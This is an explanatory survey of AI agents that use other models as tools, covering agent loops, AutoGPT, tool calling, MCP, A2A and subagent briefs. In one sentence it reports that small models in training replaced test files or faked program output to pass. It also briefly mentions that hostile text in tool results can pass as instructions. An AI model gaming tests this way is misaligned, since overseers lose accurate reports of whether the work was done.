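# AI Systems That Use Other AI Systems as Tools, and the Software That Writes Their Prompts

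## What happens when one AI system calls another

A language model takes in text and returns text. Since about 2021, developers have been building programs that join many such steps, passing text from one model to another, often without anyone reading it in between. A single request to a coding assistant may set off dozens of these exchanges, with one model searching the files, another editing them and a third checking the edit. Developers often use the same word for quite different arrangements, so this section describes the parts first.

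### The parts

Here, a *model* is a trained network that takes text, and often images, and returns text. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) describes it as stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between calls. Anything that should affect the answer must therefore be in the *prompt*, which is everything the model receives in one call: instructions, data, earlier messages and descriptions of tools. Length and price are counted in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. The *context window* is the most tokens a model can take into account in one call. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who adds that this figure has hardly changed in two years and that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000 tokens.

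A *tool* is a function that the prompt describes and that the model can call by returning text, in an agreed format, that names the function and its arguments. The program around the model, called the *scaffold* (many developers say "harness"), builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and processes the outputs. AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk, defines a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, excluding changes to the model's internals such as retraining.

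An *agent* is a model that chooses tool calls in a loop run by a scaffold until a task is done. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent or a script starts with its own prompt, tools and context window. A *composed system* is a deployed system whose result depends on several model calls, at least one of which uses a prompt written by software or another model.

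### The loop

The core of an agent fits in six lines:

```
record = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(record)
    add reply to record
    if reply contains no tool call: return reply
    add run(reply.tool, reply.arguments) to record
```

Suppose a user asks how many years passed between the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge and the opening of the Eiffel Tower, and the model's only tool is web search. On the first call, the model returns a request to search for the bridge's opening date. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, 1883, to the record. The second call receives everything the first one did, plus that request and its result, and the model returns a request to search for the tower's opening date. The scaffold adds 1889. On the third call, the model answers "six years" without calling a tool, so the loop returns that answer.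 The user wrote only the question, and the scaffold built the second and third prompts by adding the model's own output and the search results to the first. Because the record grows with each tool call, a long enough task will overrun the context window unless the scaffold shortens the record.

The search tool can be replaced with one named "research", whose function runs the same six lines with a second model and its own empty record. The outer model writes "find the year the Eiffel Tower opened" and gets back "1889". The outer loop is unchanged, but the outer agent is now an orchestrator and the inner one a subagent. Whatever the subagent read or tried while finding the answer never enters the outer record.

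### Software, models, chains and groups

Ordinary software and AI models are easy to swap as tools because a tool call looks the same whichever one answers it. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model five tools and required only that their inputs and outputs be text. The calculator, the calendar and the keyword search over Wikipedia were ordinary software, while the question-answering system and the translator were neural models. But the tools' answers deserve different amounts of trust. The calculator returns 0.29 for 400 divided by 1,400 every time, and a programmer can check why. The question-answering model returns a plausible phrase that may be false, and a false answer can look just like a true one.

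In a fixed chain of prompts, a person sets the order of the steps in advance, so the chain is not an agent, even though a model writes some of the text in the later prompts. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) defines chaining as breaking a task into steps that independent model runs can complete, with the output of one or more steps used as input to the next. In its example, the task is to make blunt feedback on a talk (too many words on the slides, a meandering presentation, no contact with the audience) friendlier and more constructive. A single prompt produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems. The chain used the same model three times, to extract the problems, brainstorm suggestions for each, and write the paragraph, and the result covered every problem.

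Agents that message each other keep their own records between messages, so an agent's next output depends on who wrote to it and in what order. A subagent, by contrast, typically returns its result and ends. In the OpenAI forum thread *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer described using this approach to have GPT-4 perform scenes from *Macbeth*, with a narrator and a separate agent for each character. Each character had its own memory and could see all the dialogue so far. The developer conceded that GPT-4 could have recited the scenes alone.

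A model that calls a fresh copy of itself can be treated as calling a second system, even though both run on the same network, because the copy receives only the brief that the caller wrote. Each turn of an ordinary loop is also a fresh run of the same network, but it receives the full record of earlier turns, and nobody counts it as a separate system. The same forum thread includes an example, in which the developer ran the prompts of AutoGPT, an early agent program, by hand through GPT-4, with the goal of producing a short story about flowers. The model looked up what roses of different colours mean, then started a new agent to generate ideas. Its brief asked for a story about flowers "and their meanings" but left out the meanings it had found. The developer had to add a field to the command to pass earlier findings along with the request.

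A copy of the calling model works from different information but has the same abilities. The developer therefore reasoned that a copy could make no decision the caller couldn't, and removed the agent-to-agent calls, which cut the number of model calls by about half. Another participant disagreed because copies with separate prompts can reach different verdicts and so catch each other's mistakes. Willison's simpler reason for using copies is that a subagent works in its own context window, so it doesn't use up the caller's. The type of arrangement doesn't depend on whether the two networks are identical. If a program starts the copy at a set point, the arrangement is a chain; if the model calls the copy, the caller is an orchestrator; if the copies keep exchanging messages, they are a group.

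### From prompt chains to AutoGPT

Wu and colleagues built their chains for people to supervise. Users could read and edit the text between steps, and in a study with 20 participants, they got better results with the chain about 82% of the time, using the same model. The word "scaffolding" seems to come from around the same work, though its origin is unclear. AISafety.info points to an early use in *PromptChainer*, a paper on assembling chains in a visual editor. Over the next eighteen months, developers largely stopped having a person supervise the steps.

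The loop in its present form owes most to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate thoughts with actions. The three actions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a string in it, and finishing with an answer. Each action returns an observation, while a thought only lengthens the context for the next step, so the model is in effect writing part of its own next prompt. In the paper's notation, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where cₜ is the context so far and âₜ is the thought.

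ReAct's results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM model answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct's combination of thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% with reasoning alone and no Wikipedia. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct did best, scoring 60.9% against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of the failures. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

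Researchers disagree about why ReAct helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problem, rather than to interleaving thought and action. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of how models plan. It matters less for the loop's practical use, since a model that needs a search result has to stop and wait for it either way.

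In October 2022, Harrison Chase released LangChain, an open-source framework that packaged prompts, tools and the links between them as reusable code. Toolformer followed in February 2023 and trained a model to call tools. A model with 6.7 billion parameters inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers ran them and kept only those that made the following words easier to predict. They kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L⁺ is the prediction error with the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. After training on the calls that were kept, the model beat the best baseline of its own size by 5.2 to 18.6 points on three sets of fact-completion questions, and it beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It used the question-answering tool, which was another model, in 98.1% of cases, so much of its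 apparent gain came from that model's knowledge.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) made choosing a model part of the task. The system used ChatGPT to manage the specialist models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and worked in four stages.

1. ChatGPT turns the request into a task list, as *structured output*: text in a fixed format, here JSON with named fields, that a program can check and use. One field lists the earlier tasks on which a task depends.
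2. For each task the scaffold filters the available models by type, ranks them by number of downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one.
3. The scaffold runs the chosen models, in parallel where no task depends on another.
4. ChatGPT receives all the results and writes the reply.

If a user asked for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the pose shown in an existing image, ChatGPT would plan a pose-detection task and then an image-generation task that depends on it, with a placeholder for the detected pose. The sequence of stages is fixed, but ChatGPT writes the content of the plan. It does this before any specialist model has run, so a bad result in the third stage cannot change the plan made in the first.

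AutoGPT removed that restriction. Toran Bruce Richards, an Edinburgh-based developer, released it on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture investor, released the smaller BabyAGI on 2 April, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Neither involved a new model. AutoGPT's user typed in a role and a few goals, and the scaffold inserted these into a long prompt that Weng (2023) reproduces. The prompt listed constraints, including a short-term memory of about 4,000 words and a ban on asking the user for help, then twenty commands, from web search to sending a tweet. It ended with a form for the model to fill in, which had a "thoughts" section for reasoning, a plan and self-criticism, and a "command" section for one command and its arguments.

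AutoGPT ran the command and stored the result with the model's reply. It then built the next prompt from the same fixed opening, some entries from memory, the recent history and a standing instruction to pick the next command. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) points out that the "thoughts" field thus became input to the next call. The plan the model wrote in the first step therefore guided the second. When the model used the command to start a new agent, it also wrote that agent's prompt. By default a person approved each step, but a "continuous mode" removed that requirement.

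These programs became notorious for getting stuck in loops, partly because of their limited memory. Once a step dropped out of the few thousand words available and retrieval failed to bring it back, the next prompt had no record of it, so the model would reasonably propose it again. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, said in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that agents could not recognise "I've done this—I'm going in a loop". Omar's agent set out to research the market for waterproof shoes and ended up on shoelaces. Such drift is to be expected when each prompt builds on the last output. Bugs made things worse. The forum developer found that every reply entered the next prompt twice, wasting scarce space.

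Short memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. ReAct's runs also fell into repetition, on questions that successful runs nearly always answered in fewer than seven steps. Weng argues that models of the time struggled to adjust a plan after an unexpected error. AutoGPT's rule against asking for help also kept it from turning to the user, the only one who could have noticed the problem. The forum developer's replacement had a command for asking the user questions and made no agent-to-agent calls. It ran for about a hundred model calls in a row without an error.

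BabyAGI was simpler, at 105 lines of code in its stripped-down version. It kept a task list, and separate model calls carried out the top task, proposed new ones and reordered the list. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that the original only wrote text and did not act on it. When a forum user asked one variant to become a machine-learning expert, starting with tensors, it produced a short essay on tensors and seven further tasks. Tom's Hardware tried the leading agents in April 2023 and found them "more proofs of concept than useful utilities".

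### In products by late 2026

The loop is now routine software. Grootendorst's teaching version, which includes planning and subagents, takes about 600 lines. Grootendorst also compares four open-source scaffolds, Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw, and finds that the same model becomes a different agent in each. All four can read, edit and run code. Hermes and OpenClaw add a personal-assistant layer with chat connections, lasting memory and scheduled wake-ups. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), regards this as a new layer on top of agents, much as agents were a layer on top of models.

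A context window of a million tokens holds nearly 200 times AutoGPT's limit of 4,000 words, yet developers still divide work among subagents. Commercial coding tools now have this built in. The 2026 show notes of the software podcast Fragmented list Cursor's interface for running several agents side by side and the Agent Manager in Google's Antigravity. The notes also describe agents that start automatically when a code repository changes and send back a proposed edit for approval. AutoGPT's continuous mode removed human approval, but these agents need it at the end, and the notes mention that review queues keep growing.

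## Giving a model tools, including other models

One line of the six-line agent loop handles the whole tool call, running whatever tool the model has named. Errors can occur at every stage of the call, and using a second model as the tool introduces some new kinds.

### One call, step by step

The small agent in Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* has a tool that reads a room's temperature. A call to it works like this.

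1. The developer writes a definition with a name (`read_temperature`), a description in plain English and a schema, which lists the parameters, their types and which of them the model must supply. Here the only parameter is `location`, a required string.
2. The scaffold puts the definition into the prompt with the user's request.
3. The model returns a structured request in place of an answer. It contains the tool's name, the argument `"location": "living room"` and an identifier for the call.
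4. The scaffold recognises the request, checks it and runs the function.
5. The scaffold adds the result, the text "25", to the record under the same identifier and calls the model again. The model then writes that the temperature is 25°C.

A small model, with about 20 billion parameters, had a temperature tool that was not connected to a thermometer and returned 25 every time. The model couldn't tell this from its prompt, because it knows what a tool does only from the description and what a call did only from the returned text. A second tool, for turning on the heating, at first returned an empty string, and after calling it the model told the user that it had no access to any devices. When the function returned "The heat is now on" instead, the model reported the job as done. The user had never named a room, so on some runs the model made up "living room" as the argument, and on others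 it asked which room the user meant.

The check in step 4 would not catch the invented room, because "living room" is a valid string. A scaffold can mostly check only form. *SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that compares each argument's type with the definition, converts simple mismatches and returns any error to the model for another try. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes a stricter method used in production systems, where software blocks any output that would break the schema while the model is writing.

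Other checks concern what the call would do. The framework in *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) can block commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, ask the user for approval, or have a separate model judge whether a command is safe. After the call, the framework can truncate or summarise a long result to keep it from filling the context window. The result then enters the next prompt as ordinary text, so the model can mistake hostile text in it for instructions.

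Most current models have a separate output field for tool requests, and using it helps. Strehlow and colleagues ran the same model with and without this field on tasks that needed at least two tool calls. A grading model gave the answers an average of 4.20 out of 5 with the field and 3.81 when the model wrote its requests as JSON in ordinary text. In the plain-text version, a model that surrounded its JSON with other text could end the run early, because the scaffold treated the malformed request as the final answer.

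### When the tool is itself a model

In the following made-up log, a user has asked an assistant whether they can move out of their flat before the lease ends. One of the assistant's tools is a second model prompted to review leases.

```
DEFINITION IN THE ASSISTANT'S PROMPT
{"name": "review_lease",
 "description": "Answers a question about a lease. Receives only
                 the text you send.",
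 "parameters": {"question": "string", "text": "string"}}

REQUEST THE ASSISTANT RETURNS
{"id": "call_1", "name": "review_lease",
 "arguments": {
   "question": "Can the tenant end this lease early?",
   "text": "7. The term is 24 months from 1 March."}}

The scaffold builds this prompt for the second model: "You review leases. Answer in at most two sentences. Question: Can the tenant end this lease early? Text: 7. The term is 24 months from 1 March."

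RESULT THE SCAFFOLD ADDS TO THE ASSISTANT'S RECORD
{"id": "call_1",
 "result": "No. The lease runs for a fixed term of 24 months, and
            the tenant has no right to end it early."}
```

Suppose clause 19 of this lease lets the tenant leave after twelve months. The assistant did not send clause 19, so the second model interpreted clause 7 reasonably but the user got a wrong answer. The request fitted the schema, the identifiers matched and no function failed, so there was no error message, whereas a calculator given half a sum would probably have returned one.

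One difficulty with using a model as a tool is that it accepts any text, including a request that leaves out what matters. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early version in which the lead agent sent its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains, and all three had interpreted the request reasonably.

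Identical prompts can also produce different work on different runs, which makes faults hard to trace. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the searches, the sources or the tools caused the problem until they recorded every step. Poor answers can be hard to recognize, too. Human testers found that the early agents chose web pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, a bias that automatic tests had missed.

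Token use is the most measurable difference. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system with several agents uses about fifteen times as many as a chat. Waiting also adds time, because the lead agent in Anthropic's system waits for the slowest subagent in each batch before continuing.

### Which model to call

A specialist model is the obvious choice when it can do something the caller cannot, like the pose detector in HuggingGPT. The specialist's advantage may be small when both models are language models. NVIDIA trained separate experts for several kinds of tool use, then trained one general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to imitate them all. According to Lambert's lecture, the relevant expert scored 51.0 and the general model 44.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The expert scored only about one point higher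 on customer-service tasks, and the general model scored higher on work in a computer terminal, 54.0 to 50.0. A developer who adds a specialist should therefore test it against the model already in use.

A cheaper general model suits subtasks that involve a lot of reading and little judgement. In Anthropic's research system, Claude Opus 4 directed the work and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching. This pairing beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The choice of model may explain only part of that gain, because several subagents use far more tokens than one agent. Anthropic also found that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp.

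Compressing a model to save money can harm some steps more than others. Strehlow and colleagues built a system from two small open models, one to plan and evaluate and the other to write the tool calls and the final answer. They compressed the planning model to 4 bits per parameter without much harm. The same compression made models significantly less accurate at writing tool calls, so they kept the second model at full precision. The combination performed about as well as GPT-4o. Some developers also train a small model to choose which model gets each request.

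A model that calls a copy of itself gains no new ability, so the reason to do it must be separation. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gives three conditions under which a single agent can replace a group of agents and behave the same way. The agents' steps must fit into a sequence without losing information, all the agents must work from a shared history, and all must run on the same model. A solver followed by a checker meets these conditions, as do a writer and critic taking turns. Debates, independent attempts at one problem, and agents that hold private information do not.

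Li then reduced three qualifying systems, each of which made three or four calls to GPT-4o-mini, to one call each. The single-call versions used 54% fewer tokens on average and took half the time. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. It stayed at 100% on a programming test, but Li checked only that the code was syntactically valid. On this evidence, a separate copy of a model is worth using when it should work in parallel, start from a clean record, or reach a verdict without reading another copy's.

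### How models learn to call tools

Toolformer learned to use five fixed tools. Today's models must handle tools written after their training ended, so developers train them in the general skill of matching requests to tool definitions.

Lambert describes two main stages in training a model to use tools. First, the model learns to imitate transcripts of tool use, each of which begins with tool definitions, as a real prompt would. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a simulated workplace, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. The training software leaves the tools' outputs out of its error calculation, so the model learns to write requests rather than predict the replies.

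The second stage requires a huge number of practice environments. For Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, developers created more than 51 million sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers), some with imitation versions of Gmail and Slack. A single attempt at a task could involve thousands of tool calls. A model can succeed in these environments without doing the work. During the training of TMax, a family of small models for terminal work, the models sometimes replaced the test files with ones that did nothing or faked a program's output.

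What a model learns is also partly specific to the scaffold it trained with. In its Polar experiment, NVIDIA trained the same model on the same tasks through two coding scaffolds and measured it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model's score rose from 3.8 to 26.4 with Codex, which was unfamiliar to it, and from 34.6 to 35.2 with Qwen Code, which it already handled well. A model that seems bad at using tools may only be new to the format, so Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are now trained through several scaffolds.

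Benchmarks for tool use have become harder as models have improved. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard checks whether the tool name and arguments exactly match the expected ones. ToolBench tests whether a model can choose among more than 16,000 real APIs. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a whole task on a real computer system and runs tests on the outcome. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, adds a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts at a task. If a model completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, although it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts.

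The June 2026 scores Lambert gives for Nemotron 3 Ultra show the level an open model has reached and how much each stage of training added. In the last stage, the model imitated NVIDIA's experts.

| Benchmark | After imitating transcripts | After reinforcement learning | After imitating the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, telecom | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
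| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |

The gains are largest on tasks that depend most on long runs of tool calls, and smallest on software bugs, where the model was already fairly good after the first stage. Model size still affects performance. The best open model under 10 billion parameters, TMax-9B, scores 27.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Protocols for tools and remote agents

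Without a common standard, each application needs its own code for each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets the owner of a service write one connector, called a server, that any compatible scaffold can use. The scaffold gets a list of tools from each server, adds their definitions to the prompt and sends each tool request to the server that provides the tool. A server can also offer read-only data and prompt templates.

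The model handles this as ordinary tool calling. Educated Guesswork points out that a new protocol with a completely different syntax would require changes to the scaffold but not to the model. The protocol also works the same way whether the server passes a request to a database or to another model.

Model Context Protocol (2026) made the protocol stateless in the version released on 28 July. Each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can respond. If a tool has to keep state between calls, such as an open shopping basket, it returns a reference that the model passes back as an argument. The protocol's developers found that this works better than hidden memory because the model can carry the reference from one tool to another. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail during a call, it returns a request for it, and the scaffold repeats the call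 with the answer attached. A separate extension lets the scaffold check the progress of long jobs.

The same release discourages sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the scaffold's own model. Sampling will work for at least another year, but new tools that need a model should now use their own. The protocol's main software kits are approaching half a billion downloads a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads grew fourfold during the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are a better guide to the trend than to the number of users.

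MCP works best when the tool does a defined job on request. Another company's agent may need hours, request more information along the way and return several files. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for this kind of delegation. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The caller sends a message, which can open a task with its own identifier, state and history. The caller can then check the task's status, cancel it or collect the finished products, which Agentic AI Foundation material calls artifacts.

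The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. A company can therefore sell an agent's services while keeping the agent's workings secret, but the caller has to judge the agent by its results. Version 1.0, from March 2026, added signatures to agent cards. Callers can use a signature to confirm who issued a card, but not to tell how well the agent works.

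More than 150 organisations back the A2A protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to let Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, hand long tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, so that an assistant can start messages and calls. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its success. It gives no figures for how many tasks agents exchange this way.

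### Hundreds of tools

When tools are easy to connect, their definitions can take up many tokens. Five common workplace services, including GitHub and Slack, come with 58 tools whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything, according to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. Anthropic's engineers have seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens.

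A large context window can hold many tool definitions, but it doesn't make choosing among them easier. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* states that Claude gets significantly worse at choosing the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

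Li measured the effect with "skills", which are sets of instructions that a model picks by their descriptions, much as it picks a tool. The libraries held between 5 and 200 invented skills, and each task had one correct choice. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, and about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

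where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ came to about 92, and for GPT-4o to about 84. Li describes the pattern as a phase transition, with stable accuracy up to a threshold and then a sharp drop. But the fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini runs through roughly 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 45% at 100, which looks more like a steady slide.

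Much of the drop in accuracy came from similarity between skills. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li kept the total at 20 but used ten pairs of look-alikes, such as one skill for adding numbers and another for averaging them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. With ten skills and two look-alikes for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. The length of each skill's instructions made no clear difference. These are older models and artificial skills, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to current systems, but Anthropic sees similar confusion with real tools and newer models.

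One remedy is to group the tools and have the model choose first a group, then a tool within it. In Li's libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some of the errors this corrected may have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", only one of which counted as correct.

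Grouping tools can also make a system slower and its answers worse. Strehlow and colleagues gave an orchestrator only the names of 102 tools and the 15 groups they belonged to, and each group had its own planner, caller and evaluator. This design used 18% fewer tokens than a single model given every tool's definition, but it took two to three times as long and its answers scored lower (3.71 against 4.20 on tasks with several calls). The single model could still take all 102 tools because OpenAI's models accepted up to 128. The researchers' system dropped any tools beyond that limit.

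Anthropic's solution is to give the model a tool that searches for other tools. The prompt starts with this search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and the model uses it to find the three to five tool definitions it needs. This cut token use by 85%. On Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of MCP tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, just as GPT-4o gained less from grouping. Every search adds a delay, so Anthropic advises keeping the few most-used tools loaded and skipping the search when there are fewer than about ten tools.

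Loading tool definitions on demand does not help every model. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) tested it on MCPBench, a set of long tasks that use live MCP servers. With every definition loaded, the large model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 4.38 out of 10 for completing its tasks. Its score fell to 4.11 when it had to open one server at a time, and to 3.62 when it saw only tool names at first and had to request each full definition. The researchers attribute the drop to a lack of training with partial lists. They then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to load tools on demand and call them from code. This raised its score from 2.36 to 4.15, close to the best score of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about 250 times larger.

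All of these methods depend on the tool definitions, since a search or a list of names can only match what the developer wrote. Anthropic contrasts a tool named `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with one named `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what the user can search by and what the tool returns. Sample calls can show details that a schema cannot express, such as whether to write a date as "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06". In Anthropic's tests, adding sample calls raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%.

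A model can write some tool descriptions itself. Anthropic built an agent that receives a faulty MCP tool, tries it dozens of times and rewrites its description to help later users avoid the problems it found. Agents using the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the earlier mistakes. These tools were flawed to begin with, so rewriting a description that is already clear would help less. Anthropic does not report how many tools or tasks the 40% figure covers.

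## Writing the next prompt and checking the answer

A tool's definition stays the same from one call to the next, but each call needs its own prompt, and in a long chain no person has time to write it. Nor does anyone read each reply before a program acts on it. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 500 supplier contracts lack an audit clause, one that lets the company inspect the supplier's records. One model call per contract would do, but that means writing 500 prompts and turning 500 replies into a single list. (The contracts and counts in this example are fictional.)

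### Filling in a template

The simplest method is a template, which is fixed text with placeholders that a program fills in. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications, including some from Uber and Microsoft. The four most common components were an instruction, context, an output format and constraints. The audit template has all four, and for contract 217 it produces this prompt:

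```
Decide whether this contract gives the customer the right to audit
the supplier, meaning to inspect its records, systems or premises.
A duty to keep records does not count unless the customer may
inspect them. Use only the text below. If the answer depends on a
document that is missing from the text, choose "unclear".
Return only JSON that fits the schema.
```

Contract ID: C-217
Contract text: [full text of the contract]
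```

Only the last two lines change from one contract to the next. In *Building an internal agent*, a developer reports that subagents were most useful in this kind of arrangement, where a program gives a model one specific decision to make and then takes back control.

Because every contract gets the same question, the answers are comparable, but any flaw in the template affects all 500. Filling in the template can also lose text without causing an error. If the software fails to read a scanned PDF, the program puts an empty string in the placeholder, and the model may well answer that the clause is absent. Checking the length of the contract text before sending it would catch this.

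### Having a model write the brief

A template works when the developer knows the subtasks in advance, but an orchestrator that works them out along the way has to write each prompt itself. In *Building an internal agent*, the parent agent calls `subagent(agent_name, prompt, files)`, so it writes the brief and chooses which files the subagent can read. *SemaClaw* (2026) identifies the weakness of such an interface as the lack of a typed contract behind the prompt. The scaffold therefore cannot detect an omission like the missing clause 19 in the lease example.

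Anthropic's engineers concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Their early brief about the semiconductor shortage had only a vague objective, so two of the three subagents duplicated each other's work. A better brief for one of the subagents might read: "List the main causes of the 2021 shortage of chips for cars. Use company filings and the trade press. Return up to five causes, each with a source. Another agent is covering supply chains in 2025, so leave those out."

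The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds success criteria and a point at which the subagent should stop and report uncertainty. Some of Anthropic's early agents needed such a limit because they searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Others started 50 subagents for a simple question. The engineers then specified in the prompts how much effort each kind of task needed: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

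A subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, so it also needs to be told what earlier agents found out. For this reason, *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs orchestrators to make every brief self-contained. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator can attach notes to a brief, such as a list of false statements with their counterexamples, or a scouting agent's memo on useful existing lemmas so the next agent doesn't have to search for them again.

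Even a detailed brief can send a subagent after the wrong thing. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models lists of facts to look up, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each item to a copy of the same model that had web access. One item was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. As orchestrator, GPT-5 asked for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015.

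GPT-5 often added such details, and their accuracy depended on whether it knew the book. When it had to delegate, 93% of its additions about the type of work (book, film, song) were correct for books from before its training ended, but only 6% were correct for later books. Across all models and subjects, accuracy fell from 77% on older facts to 66% on newer ones when models had to delegate, but only from 77% to 75% for the single agent.

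Forbidding orchestrators from adding details to a brief would also remove helpful ones. One orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. Sending the user's own words along with the brief is a modest precaution that gives the subagent a chance to notice a mismatch between the two.

### AOrchestra's four-part subagents

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, built a system that takes this precaution on general research questions. They describe any agent as four parts,

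Φ = (I, C, T, M)

where I is the instruction, including what counts as success, C is the context, T is the set of tools and M is the model. The orchestrator can do only two things: create a subagent by filling in the four parts, or finish with an answer. Each subagent returns a summary of its results, any files it produced and any error messages. For the audit, I would be the question about the clause, C the text of one contract, T empty and M probably a cheap model.

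The researchers compared AOrchestra with four other scaffolds running the same models. GAIA is a set of practical questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The figures are percentages of tasks solved on the first try.

| Benchmark | Model | AOrchestra | Best other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0 | 66.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini-3-Flash | 52.9 | 34.3 |
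| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini-3-Flash | 82.0 | 64.0 |
| GAIA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 |

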